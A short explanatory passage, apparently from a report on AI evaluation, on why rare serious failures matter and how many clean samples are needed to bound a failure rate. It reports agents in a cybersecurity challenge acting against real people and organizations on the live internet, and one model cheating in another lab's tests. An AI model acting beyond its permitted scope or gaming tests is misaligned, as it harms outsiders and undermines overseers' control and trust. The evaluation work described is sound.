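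A few failures can matter a great deal if they are serious. In 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, similar to Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but the consequences could have been much worse than those of a shortcut on a simulated task. Since all 122 runs used the same challenge, the 8% is a poor estimate of how often agents would do this elsewhere.

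The number of samples a developer needs therefore depends on the harm. If a minor fault, such as a missing disclaimer, is acceptable in up to 1% of answers, 300 clean answers to different, representative prompts are enough to support the claim. For a failure that must happen less than once in a million answers, the same standard of evidence requires three million clean answers.
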